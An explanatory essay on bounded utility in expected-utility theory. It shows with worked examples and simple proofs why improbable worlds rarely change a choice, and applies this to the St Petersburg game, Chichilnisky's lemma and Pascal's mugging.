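# Bounded utility and why tiny-probability worlds rarely change an expected-utility choice

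## Expected utility, bounds and improbable worlds

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when the results are uncertain. For each option, the agent scores each possible result by how good it would be, multiplies the score by the result's probability, and adds up the products. The agent then picks the option with the highest total. Results that are extremely improbable and also extremely good or bad have been a problem for the theory for three centuries, because a tiny probability times a large enough score can outweigh everything else in the sum. One remedy is to suppose that the scores are bounded utilities, meaning that they have a maximum and a minimum.

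Suppose a woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. Rain is more likely than not, and she leans towards taking the umbrella. A companion objects that it will slow her down by a second or two, that the delay might hold up a passing driver, and that the consequences might spread until they end in a war. Nobody can prove this impossible. Most people would say the chance is too small to affect her choice, but a war is vastly worse than wet clothes, and it is not obvious how small a chance has to be before it stops mattering.

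The question arises in two old puzzles. In his seventeenth-century wager, Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost. In a modern variant, Pascal's mugging, the reward is finite but enormous. The second puzzle is the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, although the player will almost certainly win little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the game to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713.

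### Worlds, options and the formula

An *option* is something the agent can choose. A *world* is a complete way things might be, including everything outside the agent's control that affects the result. An option and a world together determine an *outcome*, and the agent's *utility* function, u, assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The *probability* of a world, p, is how likely that world is to be the actual one. It can be the agent's degree of belief or an objective chance, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

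The umbrella example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, where worlds go by the name of states and options by the name of acts. With the numbers used there, and with the far-fetched war left out for now, the choice looks like this:

| Option | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 5 |
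| Leave the umbrella | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry, unencumbered) | 4 |

"Rain" and "no rain" each lump together a great many worlds, which is harmless as long as the differences between those worlds do not affect the outcome. The *expected utility* of an option a is the sum, over all worlds w, of the probability of the world times the utility of the option in it:

EU(a) = Σ p(w) · u(a, w)

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5, so the walker should take it.

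The sum works for finitely many worlds. If the possibilities form a continuum, each single one may have probability zero, and a sum over them would miss everything. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the example of a prize of x years of happy life, where x is a random real number between 0 and 1. An integral then takes the place of the sum:

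EU(a) = ∫ u(a, w) dP(w)

Here P assigns probabilities to sets of worlds, such as all those in which x lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the integral uses these probabilities to average the option's utility over worlds.

Both formulas use the same probabilities for every option, which is compatible with the agent having some influence on events. In the companion's story, the walker's choice may well determine whether the war breaks out. But p is the probability that she lives in the kind of world where a two-second delay would lead to war, and her choice doesn't affect that. The assumption that probabilities are the same for every option fails in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has stocked a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice, so that the choice is evidence about which world is actual. Philosophers disagree about how to define expected utility in that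 case. The rival definitions agree when the worlds are independent of the options and the world and option together determine the outcome.

### What the numbers measure

A utility of 5 has meaning only relative to a scale, and the scale's two end points are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holidays to explain how utility is measured. An agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4, and these numbers describe the same preferences equally well.

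Replacing u with c·u + d, where c is any positive number and d is any number, doesn't change any choice. Because the probabilities of the worlds add up to 1, each option's expected utility changes from EU to c·EU + d. The differences between the options' expected utilities are therefore all multiplied by c, and the options keep their order.

Other changes to the utilities can alter choices even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. If the walker's utilities are 2 for getting wet, 4 for staying dry with the umbrella and 8 for staying dry without it, the order is the same as in the table, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Staying dry with the umbrella was halfway between the worst and best outcomes on the first scale, but is only a third of the way up on the second. With a 0.4 chance of dry weather, carrying the umbrella is the better choice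 only if that position is above 0.4.

A utility can only be large in comparison with some other difference in utility, and the risks an agent will accept show how large it is. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper by Beckstead and Thomas, Francis mentions the risk of being killed by a car on the way to the shops, and judges that someone who stayed in for that reason and let the toilet paper run out would be too timid. If the risk were one in ten million (an invented figure), anyone who is right to go anyway must regard death as worse than staying at home by less than about ten million times the benefit of the shopping, which is a very large but finite multiple.

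### Bounded utility

A utility function is *bounded* when all its values lie between two finite numbers. The *range*, R, is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities that any outcome can have. (If utilities approach a limit without reaching it, the limit counts as the highest or lowest value.) R covers every outcome the agent could face, not just those in the current decision. The utilities in the umbrella table run from 0 to 10, but wars and golden ages belong on the same scale, so the walker's R is presumably far greater than 10. Rescaling multiplies both R and the difference between two options by the factor c, so the ratio between them stays the same. A scale on which R equals 1 is often convenient.

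One might think that a bound requires a best possible outcome, or a point past which improvements stop counting. It requires neither. Consider outcomes that differ only in the number N of lives saved, and let

u(N) = N/(N + 10¹⁰)

| Lives saved, N | Utility, u(N) | Added by one more life (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁰ (ten billion) | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10¹² | 0.990 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
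| 10²⁰ | 0.9999999999 | 10⁻³⁰ |

Every additional life raises the utility. The gap between u(N) and 1 is 10¹⁰/(N + 10¹⁰), which shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero, so R is 1 although no outcome has a utility of 1. When N is far below 10¹⁰, the function is nearly a straight line, so saving a million lives has a million times the utility of saving one, to within one part in ten thousand.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a series of examples that illustrate the effect on choices. Charity A saves one life for certain, Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and Charity Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷. An agent who counts every life equally, without limit, values both B and Z at ten expected lives and prefers either of them to A. With the function above, A has an expected utility of about 10⁻¹⁰ and B of about 10⁻⁹, so B still beats A by a factor of ten, and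 the agent treats ordinary gambles much as before. Z has an expected utility of just under 10⁻²⁶, so the agent no longer chooses it over A. Increasing the number of lives Z might save would not change this, because no number of lives has a utility above 1.

This function can be read as implying that the ten-billionth life is worth less than the first, because the value of lives itself levels off. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of such a claim for many kinds of goods, but they point out that utility can be bounded even if value is not. Utility here governs choices between uncertain prospects. An agent might hold that two billion lives are exactly twice as valuable as one billion, and still be so averse to risk about value that the utility of good outcomes levels off. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the reasons for and against them differ.

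A bound also requires more than diminishing returns. In a 1728 letter to Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed two ways to give the St Petersburg game a finite expected utility. The first was to suppose that sums beyond ten or twenty million coins bring no further pleasure, which makes utility bounded (and, unlike the function for lives, completely flat from that point on). The second was to suppose that the utility of money grows as its square root. Each coin then adds less than the one before, but utility is still unbounded, because four times the money always brings twice the utility. With such a function, a large enough prize will outweigh any small probability.

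### Limits of other kinds

A limit on the money or lives the world can supply is easy to mistake for a limit on utility. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank, but this objection concerns the supply of money. A limit on supply can still bound utility. If the universe had room for at most 10⁵⁰ lives, even an agent who counted each life equally would have a bounded utility function of lives. But that bound would exclude very little. The function's range would be 10⁵⁰ times the value of a single life, so a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of filling the universe would still outweigh saving one person for certain. Utility can also be bounded without any limit on the number of lives. For example, the utility function N/(N + 10¹⁰), where N is the number of lives, stays below 1 however large N is.

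*Bounded rationality* is a separate subject from bounded utility and concerns agents with limited computing power. The chapter on it in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* covers ways to avoid and reduce computational burdens. An agent's utilities can be bounded or unbounded whether or not its computing power is limited.

An agent's utilities can all be finite without being bounded, just as every whole number is finite but no finite number is at least as large as all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the St Petersburg game, expected utility theory already contains a bound. The argument there rests on the continuity axiom: if an agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B. If C had infinite utility, no such lottery would exist, because even the slightest chance of C would be better than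 B. The axiom therefore excludes infinite utilities, but deriving a bound also requires assuming that the agent's preferences extend to lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes, such as the St Petersburg game. An agent who ranks only lotteries with finitely many prizes can satisfy the axiom even if its utility rises linearly with the number of lives, without limit. It seems best, then, to treat the bound as an assumption about a particular agent and ask what follows from it.

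### The claim

Suppose that worlds in which the umbrella leads to the companion's war have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and that the war has a utility of −L on the scale of the table. This lowers the expected utility of taking the umbrella by about L × 10⁻¹⁵. Taking the umbrella was ahead by 1, so it stays ahead unless L is greater than about 10¹⁵, which is a hundred trillion times the difference between the wet walk and the perfect one. If the walker's utilities never go that low, she can disregard the story without knowing more about the war. She cannot do so if her utilities have no lower bound, because for any probability above zero, some catastrophe would be bad enough to reverse the choice.

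The same reasoning applies to far-fetched benefits, and it generalises. If an agent maximises expected utility and its utilities all lie within a finite range, then a set of worlds with a small enough total probability will not change its choice, unless its best options are tied or nearly tied in expected utility across the other worlds. How small the probability must be depends on how large the best option's lead is relative to R, and a short perturbation argument gives the exact relation.

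## The perturbation argument

The umbrella calculation dealt with one story about one catastrophe. A walker who took such stories seriously would soon have many more, some against the umbrella and some for it, too many to work through one at a time. The perturbation argument covers them all together. It treats the improbable worlds as a small change, or perturbation, to a calculation made without them, and sets a limit on how large that change can be. The argument is elementary and applies to any two options, a and b.

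### Splitting the sum

Let S be a set of worlds with total probability ε. The gap between the options, G = EU(a) − EU(b), is a sum over all worlds. Every world is either outside S or in it, so the sum falls into two parts:

G = G₀ + Gₛ

G₀ = Σ p(w) · [u(a, w) − u(b, w)], over the worlds outside S

Gₛ = Σ p(w) · [u(a, w) − u(b, w)], over the worlds in S

In any one world, the utilities of a and b both lie within the range, so they differ by at most R. The square bracket therefore lies between −R and +R. Each bracket in the second sum has the probability of its world as a weight, and these weights add up to ε. Hence

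−Rε ≤ Gₛ ≤ +Rε

Whatever happens in S, it shifts the comparison by at most Rε in either direction. The same inequality holds for integrals.

G₀ uses the original probabilities, which add up to 1 − ε outside S. An agent who neglects S would normally rescale them to add up to 1. This multiplies G₀ by 1/(1 − ε), which slightly increases its magnitude but cannot change its sign. So the agent chooses a if G₀ is positive and b if it is negative.

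The inequality uses R because the argument assumes nothing about S. An agent who knows that a and b never differ by more than a smaller amount r in S can replace R with r everywhere below.

### Three results

Suppose first that G₀, a's lead outside S, is more than Rε. Since Gₛ is at least −Rε, G is at least G₀ − Rε, which is positive. So a is the better option, whatever happens in S.

No smaller multiple of Rε is a sufficient lead. For example, 0.99Rε is too small. Suppose a leads by 0.995Rε outside S, but in every world in S a has the lowest possible utility and b the highest. Then Gₛ is −Rε, and b wins by 0.005Rε. The same construction rules out any other constant below 1. If the utilities approach their limits without reaching them, values close enough to the limits have the same effect. When the lead is exactly Rε, S can at most produce a tie.

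Often an agent has already included S in the calculation, using rough guesses about what would happen there, and wants to know whether better guesses could have changed the choice. It knows the total gap G but may not know how much of G comes from S. If G is greater than 2Rε, better guesses could not have changed the choice. They would replace Gₛ with another value, but both values lie between −Rε and +Rε, so G would change by at most 2Rε and stay positive.

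The factor of 2 is there because S may already be contributing as much as it can in favour of a. Suppose that Gₛ is +Rε and G₀ is slightly less than Rε, so that the total gap is slightly less than 2Rε. If the agent now exchanges the two options' utilities throughout S, Gₛ becomes −Rε and b comes out ahead. So this constant can't be improved either. (The smaller lead of Rε is enough if the rewriting affects only one of the two options, because one option's utility in a world can change by at most R.)

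The third result is that an agent who neglects S loses at most Rε in expected utility. Unlike the first two results, it requires no lead, so it holds even when the options tie outside S. Suppose the agent chooses a, so that G₀ is zero or positive. If b is in fact better, its advantage is −G₀ − Gₛ. Since −G₀ is at most zero and −Gₛ is at most Rε, this advantage is at most Rε. The loss equals Rε if the options tie outside S and Gₛ = −Rε.

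An agent that trusts a false story about S can lose twice as much as one that leaves S out. Suppose that b is ahead by Rε outside S, and that the agent believes a is ahead by Rε in S. The agent sees a tie and may choose a. If b is actually ahead by Rε in S, the agent loses 2Rε. No false story can lead to a larger loss, by the same reasoning as for the second result. An agent with no idea of what would happen in S therefore has a smaller maximum loss if it leaves S out than if it invents utilities for it.

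### An example with numbers

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100, so R = 100, and S has a probability of ε = 0.000001, so Rε = 0.0001. In every world outside S, option a has a utility of 60 and option b a utility of 59. These worlds give a an expected-utility lead of 0.999999 × 1, and the worlds in S can raise or lower that lead by at most 0.0001. The table compares this pair with two much closer pairs.

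| Lead of a outside S | Total gap if S favours b as much as possible | Total gap if S favours a as much as possible | Can S reverse the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999999 (60 against 59) | 0.999899 | 1.000099 | No |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0002 | No, but it can produce a tie |
| 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 0.00015 | Yes |

In the first row, the lead is almost ten thousand times as large as the greatest possible disturbance, so the agent can choose a without asking what S contains. Even if S held the worst outcome on the agent's scale if it chose a and the best if it chose b, a would still be the right choice.

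The last row also shows why the second result needs 2Rε. Suppose the agent has included S in its calculation and found a total gap of 0.00015, which is larger than Rε. But two thirds of that gap comes from S, and if the agent's guesses about S are as wrong as they can be, the true total is −0.00005. The agent can safely skip further inquiry only if the total gap is above 0.0002.

In the last row, an agent that neglects S loses at most 0.00005 in expected utility, because its chosen option leads by 0.00005 outside S and S can shift the comparison by at most 0.0001. If the options were exactly tied outside S, the loss could reach 0.0001, which is still only a ten-thousandth of the difference between utilities of 60 and 59.

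### What it is worth to learn about the improbable worlds

Before choosing, an agent might try to find out whether the actual world is in S. The *value of information* is how much it raises expected utility when the agent can use it to choose, leaving aside the resources needed to get it. If G₀ and Gₛ have the same sign, the agent will choose the same option whatever it learns, so the information is worth nothing. If they have opposite signs, the agent can choose one option outside S and the other within it, and the information is worth the smaller of |G₀| and |Gₛ|. In the last row of the table, a leads by 0.00005 outside S, and b may lead by 0.0001 within it. An uninformed agent would then choose b, and learning whether the world is in S would be worth 0.00005. The value can never exceed |Gₛ|, so it is at most Rε.

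The same limit holds for much better information. Suppose one agent neglects S, while another learns for free which world in S is actual, or that none of them is. If the actual world is outside S, both agents make the same choice, because ruling S out and neglecting it lead to the same comparison of the options. Their choices can differ only in the worlds in S, which have a total probability of ε, and in each of these the informed agent does better by at most R. Complete knowledge of S is therefore worth at most Rε to an agent who would otherwise neglect it.

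By thinking about S, the walker can usually do no more than work out more carefully how bad a war would be and which choice would make it more likely. She does not learn whether she lives in a world where a short delay leads to war. The more careful estimate is also worth no more than Rε, because even a perfect calculation improves on ignoring S by no more than that. If an hour of such thinking would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, then with the numbers above the loss would be a hundred times the most the hour could gain, so the agent should not begin. The bound applies only to what the thinking reveals about S, so an inquiry that also taught the agent something about ordinary worlds could be worth much more.

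Optimisation theory has a related measure, the "decision-stability margin", which *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) defines for problems with uncertain costs. It is the largest fraction of the actual uncertainty under which the decision based on average costs remains, on average, unaffected. The distance from the average costs to the nearest point where the best decision changes, measured in units of the noise, guarantees a margin. The ratio of G₀ to Rε is similar to this distance, since it measures the lead in units of the largest disturbance that S can cause.

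### Small errors in the probabilities

The argument so far holds the probabilities fixed and varies the utilities in S. A parallel argument applies when an agent has the utilities right but the probabilities slightly wrong.

Let P be the right probabilities and Q the ones the agent uses. The *total variation distance* between them, t, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of worlds. If the right probability of rain is 0.6 and the walker uses 0.5, t is 0.1. Loosely, t is how much probability one would have to move to turn Q into P.

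*Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of t as the largest difference that switching from P to Q can make to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. An option's utility is such a quantity when rescaled so that the lowest utility is 0 and R is 1. On the original scale, the switch therefore changes each option's expected utility by at most Rt and the gap between two options by at most 2Rt. If the gap is larger than 2Rt, the agent makes the same choice with Q as with P. The underlying inequality is standard. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024), for instance, uses it to limit the error from treating a bidder's best response as constant across similar observations.

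For utilities between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result about regret. An agent who chooses the best option under Q loses at most 2t in expected utility under P. With a range of R, the limit is 2Rt. To see why, let a be the best option under P and b the best option under Q. Moving from P to Q lowers the expected utility of a by at most Rt. Under Q, b is at least as good as a. Moving back to P lowers the expected utility of b by at most another Rt. So under P, b falls short of a by at most 2Rt.

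The agent can lose the full 2Rt. Suppose there are two worlds that are equally likely under Q, while their correct probabilities, given by P, are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. Option a has the highest possible utility in the first world and the lowest in the second, and option b has the reverse. The options tie under Q, so the agent may pick b, even though a is better by 2Rt under P.

Neglecting S is an error in the probabilities that moves ε from S to the other worlds, in proportion to their existing probabilities, so t equals ε. The general result then bounds the regret by 2Rε, although the third result above showed that the agent can lose at most Rε. The bound for neglect is tighter because neglect leaves the relative probabilities of the other worlds unchanged. An arbitrary error of the same size can move probability from worlds that favour one option to worlds that favour the other, and the removal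 and the addition then both shift the comparison in the same direction.

Operations researchers worked on this kind of question in the 1960s to help people who could not settle on exact probabilities. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, asked how far someone would have to shift an initial estimate before a different option became best, and gave an algorithm for finding the smallest such shift. The umbrella example can be solved without the algorithm. If the probability of rain is q, the walker's expected utility is 10(1 − q) if she leaves the umbrella and 5 if she takes it. These are equal when q is 0.5. She started from 0.6, so she would have to move 0.1 of probability from rain to no rain.

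The total variation bound is more conservative. With the four outcomes in her table, R is 10 and the gap is 1, so the bound guarantees her choice only against shifts smaller than 0.05. This is because the bound also covers options at opposite ends of the utility range, while her two options differ by only 5 in each kind of weather.

Pierce and Folks (1969), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, looked instead for the nearest probabilities at which switching decisions would save a fixed amount s. At any nearer probabilities, the original decision falls short of the best by less than s. The bound also gives a rough answer to this question. The gap falls by at most 2R for each unit of probability moved, so at least (G + s)/(2R) of probability must move before a switch can save s.

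A small change in an agent's beliefs can affect an option's expected utility in the same way as a change to the option's outcomes on a small set of worlds. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca 2023) considers a sequence of beliefs that converges to the agent's actual belief. It shows that, for each belief in the sequence, one can keep the actual belief and instead substitute a single fixed outcome on some set of worlds, so that the option has the same expected utility as it would under the changed belief. The probability of that set shrinks to zero as the beliefs converge. The proof requires bounded options and a belief whose probability divides into arbitrarily small pieces. An experimenter who cannot reliably change beliefs can therefore change the options on offer and see whether people's choices stay stable.

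Total variation is a strict measure of closeness. If the agent is certain that a quantity is 5, but it is certainly 5.001, then t is 1, its largest possible value, and the bound is useless. Kadane and Chuang used a less strict notion, which counts such a shift as small, in *Stable Decision Problems* (1978). They called a decision problem stable if, roughly, small enough errors in the probabilities and losses increase expected loss only slightly. They proved that a bounded loss function is stable, whatever the agent's opinion, if it varies continuously with the unknown quantity and does so uniformly across decisions. The continuity condition handles small shifts like the one from 5 to 5.001. They also found that squared error over the whole real line, which is unbounded, is unstable whatever the agent's opinion.

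### Chichilnisky's lemma

In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky formalized the perturbation argument as a definition and a lemma. She regards the result as a reason to doubt expected utility theory, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that view.

Chichilnisky's definition applies to any rule that ranks options by assigning each a number, W. She calls the options lotteries, which are functions from states of the world to outcomes. The rule is *insensitive to small-probability events* if the following holds for every pair of options x and y. W ranks x above y exactly when there is some ε > 0 such that W also ranks x′ above y′ for every x′ and y′ that differ from x and y, respectively, only on a set of probability less than ε. Within that set, the changes to both options may be as large as the agent's scale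 permits. The lemma states that expected utility is insensitive in this sense. Chichilnisky assumes that utility is bounded, as is standard in this literature, to avoid the St Petersburg paradox.

Her proof uses K, the largest absolute value that utility can take, so all utilities lie between −K and K. Suppose the expected utility of x exceeds that of y by δ, and set ε = δ/(6K). Changing x on a set of worlds with probability below ε changes its utility by at most 2K in each of those worlds, so its expected utility changes by less than 2K × δ/(6K) = δ/3. The same holds for y. Together the two changes reduce the lead by less than 2δ/3, so x stays ahead by more than δ/3. For the other direction of the definition, if x′ beats y′ after every permitted change, then x beats y, because changing nothing is permitted.

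The proof leaves a third of the lead unused, so ε can be larger. With ε = δ/4K, each option's expected utility changes by less than δ/2, so x still has the highest expected utility. If utilities span the full range from −K to K, no larger ε works. In that case R = 2K, so δ/4K equals δ/2R. Requiring the set's probability to be less than δ/2R is then the same as the condition in the second result above, that the total gap exceeds 2R times that probability.

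When the scale is not centred on zero, even δ/4K is smaller than necessary. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100, so that K and R are both 100, and x leads by δ = 1, as with the sure 60 against 59. Then δ/6K is 1/600, δ/4K is 1/400 and δ/2R is 1/200. Adding 1,000 to every utility changes none of the agent's choices, but it raises K to 1,100 and lowers the first two values to 1/6,600 and 1/4,400. The third stays at 1/200 because R does not depend on where the zero is. Chichilnisky did not need the best constant, since her definition requires only that some positive ε exists.

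She attributes the insensitivity to bounded utility together with *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. But every step of the proof also holds for probabilities that obey this rule only for finitely many events. The key inequality is only that a bounded quantity contributes no more to an average than its bound times the probability of the set on which it occurs. The inequality does require using the same probabilities to measure the size of the set and to calculate the expected utility.

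### Earlier versions, and the order of the steps

A version of this idea predates the lemma. It appears among the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 as a foundation for expected utility, and lecture notes from MIT list it as the sixth, P6. If an agent prefers f to g, then for any third option h, the worlds can be divided into finitely many cells such that the preference survives when h replaces f, or replaces g, within any one cell. Savage thus required of a rational agent something close to what the perturbation argument derives, although in P6 the division into cells may depend on h.

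Villegas introduced a later axiom, Monotone Continuity, in 1964, and the economist Kenneth Arrow adopted it in a 1971 book. It concerns a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with no world common to all of them. An example is "the next meteorite weighs more than n tonnes", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the agent prefers f to g, that preference must survive changes to the two options on an event far enough along the sequence. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, quotes Arrow's informal explanation that altering an action's consequences on a "sufficiently small" event should not affect how it compares with any other action. Arrow thus stated the perturbation argument's claim nearly three decades before her lemma, though as a requirement on preferences. She also proves that, when utilities are bounded, a ranking satisfies the axiom if and only if it is insensitive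 to rare events.

*The foundations of statistics with black swans* (Chichilnisky, 2009) retells an example Arrow used to illustrate the axiom. If someone prefers one cent to nothing, the axiom implies that they also prefer one cent with a small enough probability of death to nothing, which Arrow admitted might sound outrageous. How small the probability must be depends on how bad death is compared with how good the prize is. If death is a trillion times as bad as the cent is good, the probability must be below about one in a trillion. If the prize is a billion dollars, a much larger risk may be acceptable.

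The argument therefore depends on the order in which the quantities are fixed: first the utility function and its bound, then the pair of options, then ε, and last the changes on the improbable set. Because the changes come after ε, the same ε works for every catastrophe and windfall on the agent's scale, and for every set of worlds whose probability is below ε. In Arrow's example, the bad outcome, death, is fixed before the probability, so death only needs to have a finite utility. A single ε can cover all outcomes only if utility is bounded.

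Because ε is chosen for a particular pair of lotteries, it is not guaranteed to work for any other pair. Short statements of the result can obscure this. According to *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016), adding a catastrophe to a lottery does not change the ranking if the catastrophe's probability is low enough. This is true only if "low enough" means low enough for the two lotteries being compared, and only if the agent strictly prefers one of them. The lemma gives no ε for a tie, because neither lottery has a higher expected utility to begin with.

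An agent also can't avoid this problem by fixing one extremely small ε in advance for every choice. If R is 100 and ε is one in a billion, then Rε is 0.0000001. When two options have equal utilities throughout S and their expected utilities differ by half of Rε, changes confined to S can still reverse the choice between them.

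## How small a probability must be, and how this differs from discarding small probabilities

No single probability is small enough to ignore in every choice. But in many choices that involve far-fetched possibilities, the agent can give up something now, for certain, in return for a small chance of something much better. For these choices, it is easy to calculate the probability below which the sacrifice is not worth making.

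### The lowest probability worth paying for

Let c be the utility the agent gives up by paying, and p the probability that paying brings the prize. Let D be the distance from the agent's present utility to the upper bound. If the agent declines, its utility stays where it is. If it pays, it loses c with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it ends up better off than now by some amount b. Paying is the better option when

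p · b > (1 − p) · c, which is the same as p > c/(b + c)

However wonderful the prize, b can't exceed D. So the agent never pays unless p is greater than c/(D + c). When c is small compared with D, this is almost exactly c/D. (If D is a billion times c, the two differ by one part in a billion.)

Suppose D/c is 10⁹. The agent then won't give up c for a 10⁻¹² chance of any prize, because even a prize that took it all the way to the bound would add only 10⁻¹² × 10⁹c = 0.001c to its expected utility. But it will give up c for a 10⁻⁶ chance of a prize worth more than 10⁶c, which is only a thousandth of the way to the bound.

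The table shows, in rounded figures, what an agent would demand in return for one happy day. The bounded agent assigns N extra happy days a utility of N × 10⁹/(N + 10⁹). This function has the same shape as the earlier one for lives, with a bound of 10⁹. The unbounded agent counts every day equally.

| Probability of the prize | Smallest prize the unbounded agent accepts (days) | Smallest prize the bounded agent accepts (days) |
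|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1.001 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 111 million |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 million | 1 billion |
| 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 990 million | 100 billion |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 billion | None is large enough |

The two agents are hard to tell apart until the probability nears the threshold of 10⁻⁹. There, the payoff the bounded agent requires rises steeply, and below the threshold no payoff is large enough.

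The threshold is proportional to the sacrifice c, so an agent who would not give up a day for some remote chance might still give up a second. It also rises as the agent's situation improves, because the agent has less left to gain. Since D is at most R, the threshold is at least about c/R. This agrees with the limit of Rε on what an improbable set can contribute to a comparison.

### Pascal's mugging

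*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger demands Pascal's wallet but has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger instead offers to bring Pascal twice the wallet's value tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again at ten times the value. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal suggests one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal answers that the wallet holds ten livres, and that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less believable than a promise of 100.

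The mugger then tries another approach. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility, and Pascal confirms that his utility is unbounded and that he counts every happy day equally. The mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can use magic to provide any finite amount of utility. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger has such powers is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and the probability that he has them and will also keep any promise, however extravagant, is one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).

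The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the probability that the mugger will keep his promise at 10⁻¹⁶, so a promise of ten quadrillion extra days would make the deal fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, against a loss of one. Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinities, but the mugger assures him that everything on offer is finite. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

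Pascal's first defence was that larger promises are less believable, and he gave it up when he assigned one probability to every promise. Keeping it might not have saved him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7.6 trillion layers, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Common formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, but a very short description can specify a very large number. As Yudkowsky wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), 20 extra bits of description make a hypothesis about a million times less probable, but the stakes can grow far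 faster. A person would laugh and walk away, but Yudkowsky was worried about an artificial agent that calculated such probabilities faithfully.

Some readers objected that the stranger was just as likely to kill the people if he got the money as if he didn't, so the two possibilities cancel out. Others answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. For an agent with unbounded utility, the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal to cancel, because 3^^^^3 multiplies any difference between them.

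Suppose Pascal's utility has an upper bound a billion happy days above his present position, which is about 34,000 lifetimes of 80 years. He would then give up a day only if the probability of the mugger keeping his promise were above 10⁻⁹. He doesn't have to work out whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻³⁰, because both are far below that threshold. Even at 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger could get no more than a ten-millionth of a day's happiness out of him, or less than a hundredth of a second, whatever he promised. Pascal would hand over his wallet at that probability only if the upper bound were more than 10¹⁶ days away, or about 340 billion lifetimes.

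Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat, so the upper bound on utility doesn't protect the agent. The most the agent can lose is L, the distance from its present utility down to the lower bound. If paying reduces the probability of the catastrophe by p, the agent gains at most pL in expected utility, so it pays only if p is greater than c/L, where c is the utility it gives up by paying.

### A test for whether utility is bounded

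The threshold exactly characterises bounded utility for an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's utility has an upper bound if and only if, for each fixed sacrifice c, there is some probability above zero at which it would not make that sacrifice for a chance of any outcome. If there is a bound, any probability below c/(D + c) is low enough. If there is none, then for every sacrifice c and every probability p, some outcome lies more than c/p above the agent's present position, and the agent would sacrifice c for a chance p of that outcome. Beckstead and Thomas prove a closely related result, that under expected value theory an agent is reckless (willing to give up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enough more) exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper limit. The same test with threats in place of prizes shows whether utility has a lower bound.

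An agent's utility is bounded if there is even one chance it would refuse whatever the prize. If it would not give up one day for a one-in-a-billion chance of anything, then no outcome can be more than about a billion days better than its present position. An agent can therefore estimate its own bound by asking which chances it would refuse at any prize, which answers the complaint that nobody knows how to calculate the bound.

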